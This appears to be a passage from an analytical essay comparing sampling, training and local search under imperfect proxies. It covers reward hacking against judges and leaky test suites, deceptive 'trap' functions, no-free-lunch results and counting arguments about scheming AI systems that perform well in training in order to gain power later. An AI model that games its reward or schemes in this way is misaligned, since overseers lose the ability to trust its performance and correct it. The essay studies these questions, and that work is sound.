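In one example, three outputs are equally likely at the start and all have a true value of 0, but the proxy wrongly gives the second output a score of 1. One method can either keep the starting probabilities or change them to 70, 15 and 15 per cent. Another can keep them or change them to 33.3, 40 and 26.7 per cent. The first method can move much further from the start, with a KL divergence of 0.280 against 0.013, but moving makes the wrongly scored output less likely, so the proxy's average overestimate of true value never exceeds its starting level of 0.33. The second method can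 raise that overestimate to 0.40.

A longer calculation uses five outputs and two proxies.

| Output | Starting probability | True value | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, d and e, while proxy B overrates the most common one, a. Wahi compares best-of-n with two other methods. The first, a stand-in for training, multiplies each output's probability by e^(λU), with λ up to 20. The second, a stand-in for rewriting the prompt, can shift probability only along one fixed direction and by a limited amount.

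The average true value starts at 0.31. With proxy A, it rises to about 0.67 under the stand-in for training and then drops to 0.40. Under best-of-n, it rises to 0.68 and then drops towards 0.10 as probability concentrates on e. The stand-in for prompting ends highest, at 0.60, because it can't concentrate on e. With proxy B, that restriction doesn't help, and all three methods end below the starting value. The stand-in for prompting ends at 0.04, the stand-in for training at 0.09 and best-of-n at practically 0.

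The limit np explains part of the contrast for best-of-n. With ten draws, best-of-n can choose output e at most 5 per cent of the time, and under proxy A it does so 4.9 per cent of the time. Output a has a probability of one half, so the limit reaches 1 with only two draws and no longer restricts how often a is chosen. Under proxy B, three draws are enough to bring the true value down to 0.10.

Most of the difference between best-of-n and the stand-in for training comes from how far each one ran. At an average proxy A score of 0.923, both have an average true value of about 0.40, as theory predicts for methods that favour outputs only by their score. The stand-in for prompting doesn't select by score alone. It ends at an average proxy score of 0.79, where its average true value is 0.60, compared with 0.68 for best-of-n. It puts more weight than best-of-n on both the lowest and the highest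 scorers and less on c, the best output. Each output has its own proxy A score, so a comparison within Garrabrant's narrow band would show no difference. A gap between averages can therefore appear even when equally scored outputs are equally good.

### Judges and coding tests

More recent experiments allow some rough comparisons at equal scores. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained language models to answer school maths problems in ways that would satisfy a judge. The judge, also a language model, saw each answer but not the correct solution. The required answer format suppressed the models' reasoning, which kept their accuracy low. Training raised the share of answers that the judge accepted from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20 per cent.

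That result only compares more optimisation with less, but the published error rates also let us compare the accepted answers before and after training. We calculate from them that about 72 per cent of accepted answers were wrong before training and about 79 per cent afterwards. Someone who kept only the accepted answers from the untrained model would therefore already have had mostly wrong ones, and training made this somewhat worse. The calculation pools all the questions, and acceptance is only a threshold, which the trained model's answers may have exceeded by more than the untrained model's. Zhou found the same kind of inflation without any training when best-of-n selected solutions to programming and competition maths problems. Changing the proxy was the better remedy. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2 per cent of wrong answers instead of 71.9 per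 cent.

Coding tests come closer to a matched comparison because every program that passes gets the same score. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on 250 programming tasks and rewarded any program that passed the original tests (about three per task). About a hundred further tests per task served as the true value. In samples from the untrained model, 15.3 per cent of the programs that passed the original tests failed the further ones. During training, this share was 14.5 per cent in the first quarter of the run and 15.2 per cent in the last. The figures may weight the tasks differently, but they show no sign that training favoured wrong programs more than sampling did.

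Zhang suggests that training mostly selected errors the model already made. Fresh samples from untrained models, filtered by the original tests, contained the same characteristic wrong outputs. Training also couldn't easily separate correct programs from wrong ones that passed the tests. The method compares several programs written for the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average, but a correct program and a wrong one get the same reward if both pass, so the reward doesn't favour either. This resembles the version of the 1,000-solution problem in which the chains lead equally to all top scorers.

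This evidence is limited. A detailed audit found that only about half of the programs counted as wrong were actually wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty extra tests. The runs lasted only 400 steps, and the models had at most about 1.5 billion weights. A more finely graded proxy may also contain more errors that training can exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained against a cheap, weak grader peaked on an independent medical benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a stronger grader, it was still improving when training ended.

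Selection can also come closer to local search when a system repeats it. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that choose between several candidate actions at every turn of a task. The limits on how much selection can raise an action's probability multiply across turns, as they do for quantilizers in repeated games. With four candidates at each of ten turns, a particular series of actions could become up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely as it would be without selection. Even so, a judge flagged 0.7 per cent of attempts with this selection as reward hacking, compared with 0.9 per cent without it.

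## What a designed counterexample refutes and what it leaves open

The experiments on language models found no large, consistent gap between sampling and training at equal scores, while in the designed problems the gap was as large as the designer wanted. These results don't conflict, because one designed exception is enough to refute a claim about all problems.

| General claim | Problem that refutes it |
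|---|---|
| If most solutions are safe, a search will find a safe one | The ladder, or the original 1,000-solution problem |
| Random sampling is a fair model of any search that reaches the same score | The original 1,000-solution problem |
| At equal scores, local search is never less safe than sampling | The original 1,000-solution problem |
| At equal scores, local search is always less safe than sampling | The version whose chains lead to safe top scorers |

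If we add the word "usually" to any of these claims, a designed counterexample no longer refutes it. More designed problems wouldn't refute it either, because designers choose them for their results and not as a sample of real problems.

A counterexample can also show what an argument leaves out. An engineer might argue that a trained network is probably safe because most high-scoring networks are safe. That argument also needs evidence from training about which starting points lead to which networks.

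Some problems in computer science are known to be much harder in the worst case than in typical cases. In the 2019 discussion *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart*, one respondent pointed out that finding the neural network that best fits a dataset is NP-complete, so probably no fast method works on every dataset. Yet gradient descent does well enough on the datasets people give it, and explaining why was still an open research problem.

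### The five-bit trap

Researchers in evolutionary computation, who develop search methods modelled on natural selection, have long built problems that mislead a search. Their standard example is the trap function, which *Multiobjective hBOA, Clustering, and Scalability* traces to work by Ackley in 1987 and by Deb and Goldberg in 1991. In the five-bit version, each bit of a solution is 0 or 1, and neighbouring solutions differ in one bit. A solution scores 5 if every bit is 1, and otherwise scores 4 − u, where u is the number of 1s.

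| Number of ones | Strings | Score | Where steepest ascent ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 00000 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 00000 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 00000 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 00000 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 11111 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 11111 |

Steepest ascent, which always moves to the best neighbour, reaches the best string, 11111, from 6 of the 32 starts. A climber that tries the flips in random order and accepts the first improvement succeeds from an average of two starts, because all five flips from a string with four ones improve the score but only one leads to 11111.

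Labelling 00000 unsafe and every other string safe turns the trap into the commenter's first problem, with 97 per cent of solutions safe. If a score of 4 is good enough, a sampler returns the unsafe string half the time and steepest ascent returns it 81 per cent of the time. Lowering the top score from 5 to 4 makes the comparison exactly matched and doesn't change where any climb ends. The formula in *Analyzing the Runtime of the Gene-pool Optimal Mixing Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) already gives the all-zeros and all-ones strings the same score, k, in a trap of k bits. A climber that reaches the all-zeros string can escape only by changing all k bits at once, which becomes exponentially unlikely as k grows.

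Evolutionary computation researchers were studying genetic algorithms, without safety labels in mind. These algorithms keep a population of solutions, select the better ones and recombine their parts, in the hope that combining good parts will produce good solutions. In the five-bit trap, strings that begin with 0 score 2 on average, and those that begin with 1 score about 1.4. Strings that begin with four zeros average 3.5, against 2.5 for those that begin with four ones. Whichever bits are fixed, zeros have a higher average score than ones until all five are fixed, when the best string is 11111. *Scalability of Genetic Programming and Probabilistic Incremental Program Evolution* describes such functions as designed to thwart this kind of search.

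Deceptive functions were useful for research whether or not real problems resembled them. *Multimodal Deceptive Functions* (Deb, Horn and Goldberg, 1993) says these functions had helped researchers understand which problems are hard for genetic algorithms and how to modify the algorithms. Deb and colleagues then built functions with two best strings and many misleading ones. With six bits there are 20 misleading strings, and the number grows exponentially with string length.

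Later researchers tested new algorithms on several traps joined in a row. *Fitness inheritance in the Bayesian optimization algorithm* explains that most methods of recombining strings, like blind search, need an exponential number of trials on a row of four-bit traps. *iBOA* (2008) used rows of four-bit and five-bit traps to test an algorithm designed to learn which bits belong together.

Hill-climbing with restarts still beats random sampling at finding the best solution to a trap problem. On a row of ten five-bit traps, steepest ascent finds the best string from about one random start in 19 million, while random sampling finds it about once in 10¹⁵ draws. The trap shows only that good partial patterns can lead a search away from the best solution.

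### No free lunch

*Multiobjective hBOA, Clustering, and Scalability* also uses the inverse of the five-bit trap, which swaps the roles of ones and zeros. A search method that favours ones will do well on the trap and badly on its inverse. The no-free-lunch theorem extends this kind of trade-off to all possible problems.

Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* summarises a theorem about search methods that never try the same solution twice. Given a finite set of solutions and a finite list of possible scores, all such methods perform equally well on average across every possible way of assigning the scores. For instance, if one of four solutions is good and each is equally likely to be the good one, every such method needs 2.5 tries on average to find it. The theorem implies that for any two of these methods and any problem, there is another problem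 on which the second method does exactly as well as the first did on the original.

The theorem is about scores, but a similar result for safety is easy to derive. If we keep the scores and chains of the 1,000-solution problem but assign the ten unsafe labels at random among the 100 top scorers, the solution where a climb ends has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, the same as for a sampler. The original problem is one of about 17 trillion possible arrangements. In about a third of them, none of the unsafe labels is at the top of a chain, and climbing is then unsafe only 1 per cent of the time.

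In practice, one method may still be safer than the other. Igel and Toussaint show that the theorem's averages are equal exactly when every problem is as likely as any other problem made by shuffling its scores among the solutions. Real problems rarely meet this condition. If neighbouring solutions always have fairly similar scores, for example, many of the shuffles are impossible because they put the highest score next to the lowest. In a neural network, a slight change to the weights normally changes the loss only slightly. A limit on the number of local peaks can also break the condition by ruling out some shuffles.

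An average over all possible problems describes a world very unlike ours because, as *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) explains, nearly all of the average's weight falls on functions that are close to random.

Real problems have structure, but according to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), the fact that some problems are more likely than others doesn't by itself tell us which search algorithm to use. The same applies to safety, since hill-climbing can be more dangerous than other methods in one structured landscape and safer in another.

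### Are designed problems too cheap?

A single designed counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every problem, even if it was easy to build. Ease of construction is a more serious objection when someone uses a designed landscape as a reason to expect a failure in real training, because someone can design a landscape to support almost any conclusion.

adamShimi (2020), in *The "Backchaining to Local Search" Technique in AI Alignment*, describes a method for deciding whether a possible failure is a realistic one, and credits Evan Hubinger with introducing it. The method starts from a feared behaviour and works backwards, asking how gradient descent or another local search could produce it in an ordinary training setup.

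In adamShimi's example, a system is trained to maximise the time its camera sees a man called Tom smiling. The fear is that it will put a photograph of him smiling in front of the camera. A small change to this behaviour would make the loss much worse, so it is probably a local minimum, where a search would stay. It is also simpler than most ways of keeping a real person smiling. adamShimi infers that training would lead to this behaviour from a large region of possible models, and notes that researchers have already collected many real examples of systems gaming their objectives.

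A search that reaches a local minimum will stay there, but the inference doesn't show how the search would get there. A system that fetches the photograph but doesn't hold it up scores no better than before. Perhaps the system could first learn to turn its camera towards photographs already on the wall, and then to move them closer. A convincing case would identify intermediate behaviours like these and show that each one improves the score.

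Not finding such a path proves little by itself. adamShimi points out that someone may have overlooked the path, or that the question may not suit the method, which assumes that the failure is a specific behaviour of a trained system. The attempt can still clarify what people are worried about. Rohin Shah wrote in a comment on adamShimi's post that the technique had helped him notice that several AI safety concepts were confused.

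For the commenter's first problem, backchaining requires a safe starting network and a series of training steps that lower the loss but end at an unsafe network. The simple sphere classifier that Gilmer and colleagues trained from a perfect start is a real example, although they chose that starting point.

### Christiano's simplified optimiser

Paul Christiano defends the use of simple cases on different grounds. In *My research methodology*, he says he wants a training method that works however the facts about neural networks turn out. He therefore rejects a method if he can tell even one plausible story in which it leads to an AI system deceiving people and resisting correction. A method that is supposed to work in every case should also work in toy cases.

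The story has to be plausible, and Christiano tests its plausibility by adding detail. In one of his stories, an AI system models the world atom by atom, and people can't work out what the model implies for the things they care about. He then noticed a contradiction, because the system would have to simulate the computer it was running on. He revised the story so that the system models some parts of the world in less detail. This removed the contradiction but left people with the same difficulty, so he still counted the story against the training method.

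Christiano also responds to the objection that real neural networks are much messier than the models in his stories. He expects powerful networks to include steps similar to logical deduction and other simple kinds of reasoning. He hasn't seen a safety technique that works because a network is complicated, so he doubts that a technique would succeed on complex reasoning if it fails on simple reasoning.

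His *Aligning a toy model of optimization* goes further and removes local search altogether. It imagines a box, Opt, that takes a scoring program U and returns the highest-scoring string of n bits,

Opt(U) = argmax U(x),

for only n times the cost of scoring one string. Checking every 100-bit string would take about 10³⁰ evaluations, but the box does the job for the price of 100.

Two uses of the box are enough to build a dangerous system. The first finds a program that predicts the system's observations and rewards, and the second finds the policy that earns the most reward in the predicted world. With a long enough time horizon, that policy may gain influence over the world to secure its reward. Christiano asks whether people could use the box to build an equally capable system that remains responsive to their instructions.

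He would also value a proof that this is impossible. It would show what makes the problem hard, provide practice with such proofs, and indicate whether similar results about realistic systems would be strong enough to guide decisions.

The box always returns the best string, so starting points and basins don't affect the result, and a proof about it might not apply to gradient descent. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that local search is easier to align, because it takes many steps and people can use the current system to help evaluate the next one. But a single step of local search seems to him very similar to generating several options and choosing the best, so he would be surprised if people could make local search safe but not that kind of selection. He proposed a simple model of local search as the next step.

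### Counting schemers

The safe-majority argument also has a pessimistic counterpart, which is that training will probably find a bad solution because there are so many of them. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines this argument for schemers, his term for AI systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because performing well in training would help it pursue that goal later. So there seem to be more high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers, and, other things being equal, training should produce a schemer.

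The 1,000-solution problem is also a counterexample to this argument if we swap the safe and unsafe labels. Then 990 of the 1,000 solutions are unsafe, as are 90 of the 100 top scorers, but hill-climbing ends at a safe solution 91 per cent of the time. Counting the solutions of either kind therefore doesn't give the probability of finding one.

Carlsmith doesn't accept the simple version of the argument either, because it assumes that training is equally likely to select any individual model that earns high reward, and he sees no good reason to believe that. He compares the argument to claiming that nobody will ever build a car because most arrangements of car parts aren't cars. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every non-schemer goal. If each training step could halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps could offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million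 steps.

That calculation works only if something in training favours non-schemers. If both kinds of system earn the same reward, a million steps may do nothing to separate them. Carlsmith thinks training may favour non-schemers, since a schemer has to do extra reasoning about how good performance will help it gain power.

He gives more weight to a looser argument. There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer, so the possibility should be taken seriously unless there is a good reason why training would avoid it. He puts the overall probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for goal-directed systems that are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained with standard methods.

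Carlsmith comes closer to the question of basins when he asks which high-reward goal is nearest to the goal a system already has. If there are a hundred Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones within ten miles of someone's house, the nearest is probably Chinese. Similarly, the nearest high-reward goal may be a schemer's because there are so many schemer goals. But if the Chinese restaurants are all in one distant neighbourhood, their number matters much less. Earlier training may also have left the system close to a goal that involves no scheming. For example, a system rewarded for collecting gold coins might have learned to collect round gold objects, and a small change could be enough to correct that.

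### The parallel with memorising

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) also reject the looser argument. They compare both versions with an argument that neural networks should memorise their training data and fail on everything else. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, so a vast number of functions fit the examples. Although the fraction of those functions that also get most other sums right is too small for ordinary mathematical software to calculate, trained networks do work on new sums.

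Belrose and Pope trace both mistakes to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour one. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

Their parallel refutes an argument based on counting functions, but counting weight settings can give a very different answer, because many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. The random networks that Pakman and colleagues counted, for example, typically did far better than guessing on new images. So the success of trained networks doesn't show that every way of counting fails.

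Some readers of Belrose and Pope's essay therefore defended a weighted version, in which each goal counts in proportion to how likely training is to favour it. One thought that bad goals would still far outnumber good ones under any reasonable weighting. Another asked what counting the goals adds once they are weighted. The fact that most lottery tickets lose is a good reason to expect a given ticket to lose only because every ticket has the same chance. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the chance of heads is close to 0.6.

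The same reader cited an experiment in which an agent learned to run to the right-hand end of a video game level instead of learning to collect the coin, which was always at that end. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem, although countless strange goals would also have fitted those episodes.

Scheming may be harder to correct than the agent's mistake, which became visible once the coin moved, just as memorising shows up when someone tests a network on new data. A schemer would try to pass any such test. Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1 per cent also needs more support than the failure of a counting argument, since a bad argument for a high probability isn't evidence for a low one. They do briefly offer some positive reasons, such as the tendency of networks to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change.

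*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates the difficulty with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if one chooses the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one chooses its midpoint at random along a random radius, and 1/4 if one chooses its midpoint at random from the whole disc. The puzzle has no single answer until someone specifies how to choose the line, just as the 1,000-solution problem has no single chance of an unsafe result until someone specifies the search method.

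One reader replied that if a huge network's weights were chosen at random, friendly systems would be a vanishingly small fraction of the capable ones under almost any method of choosing, unless someone built very specific information into it. The post's author answered that perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet natural selection has produced legs many times. The author agreed that counting arguments provide some evidence, but thought they should carry less weight the further they are from how people train AI systems.
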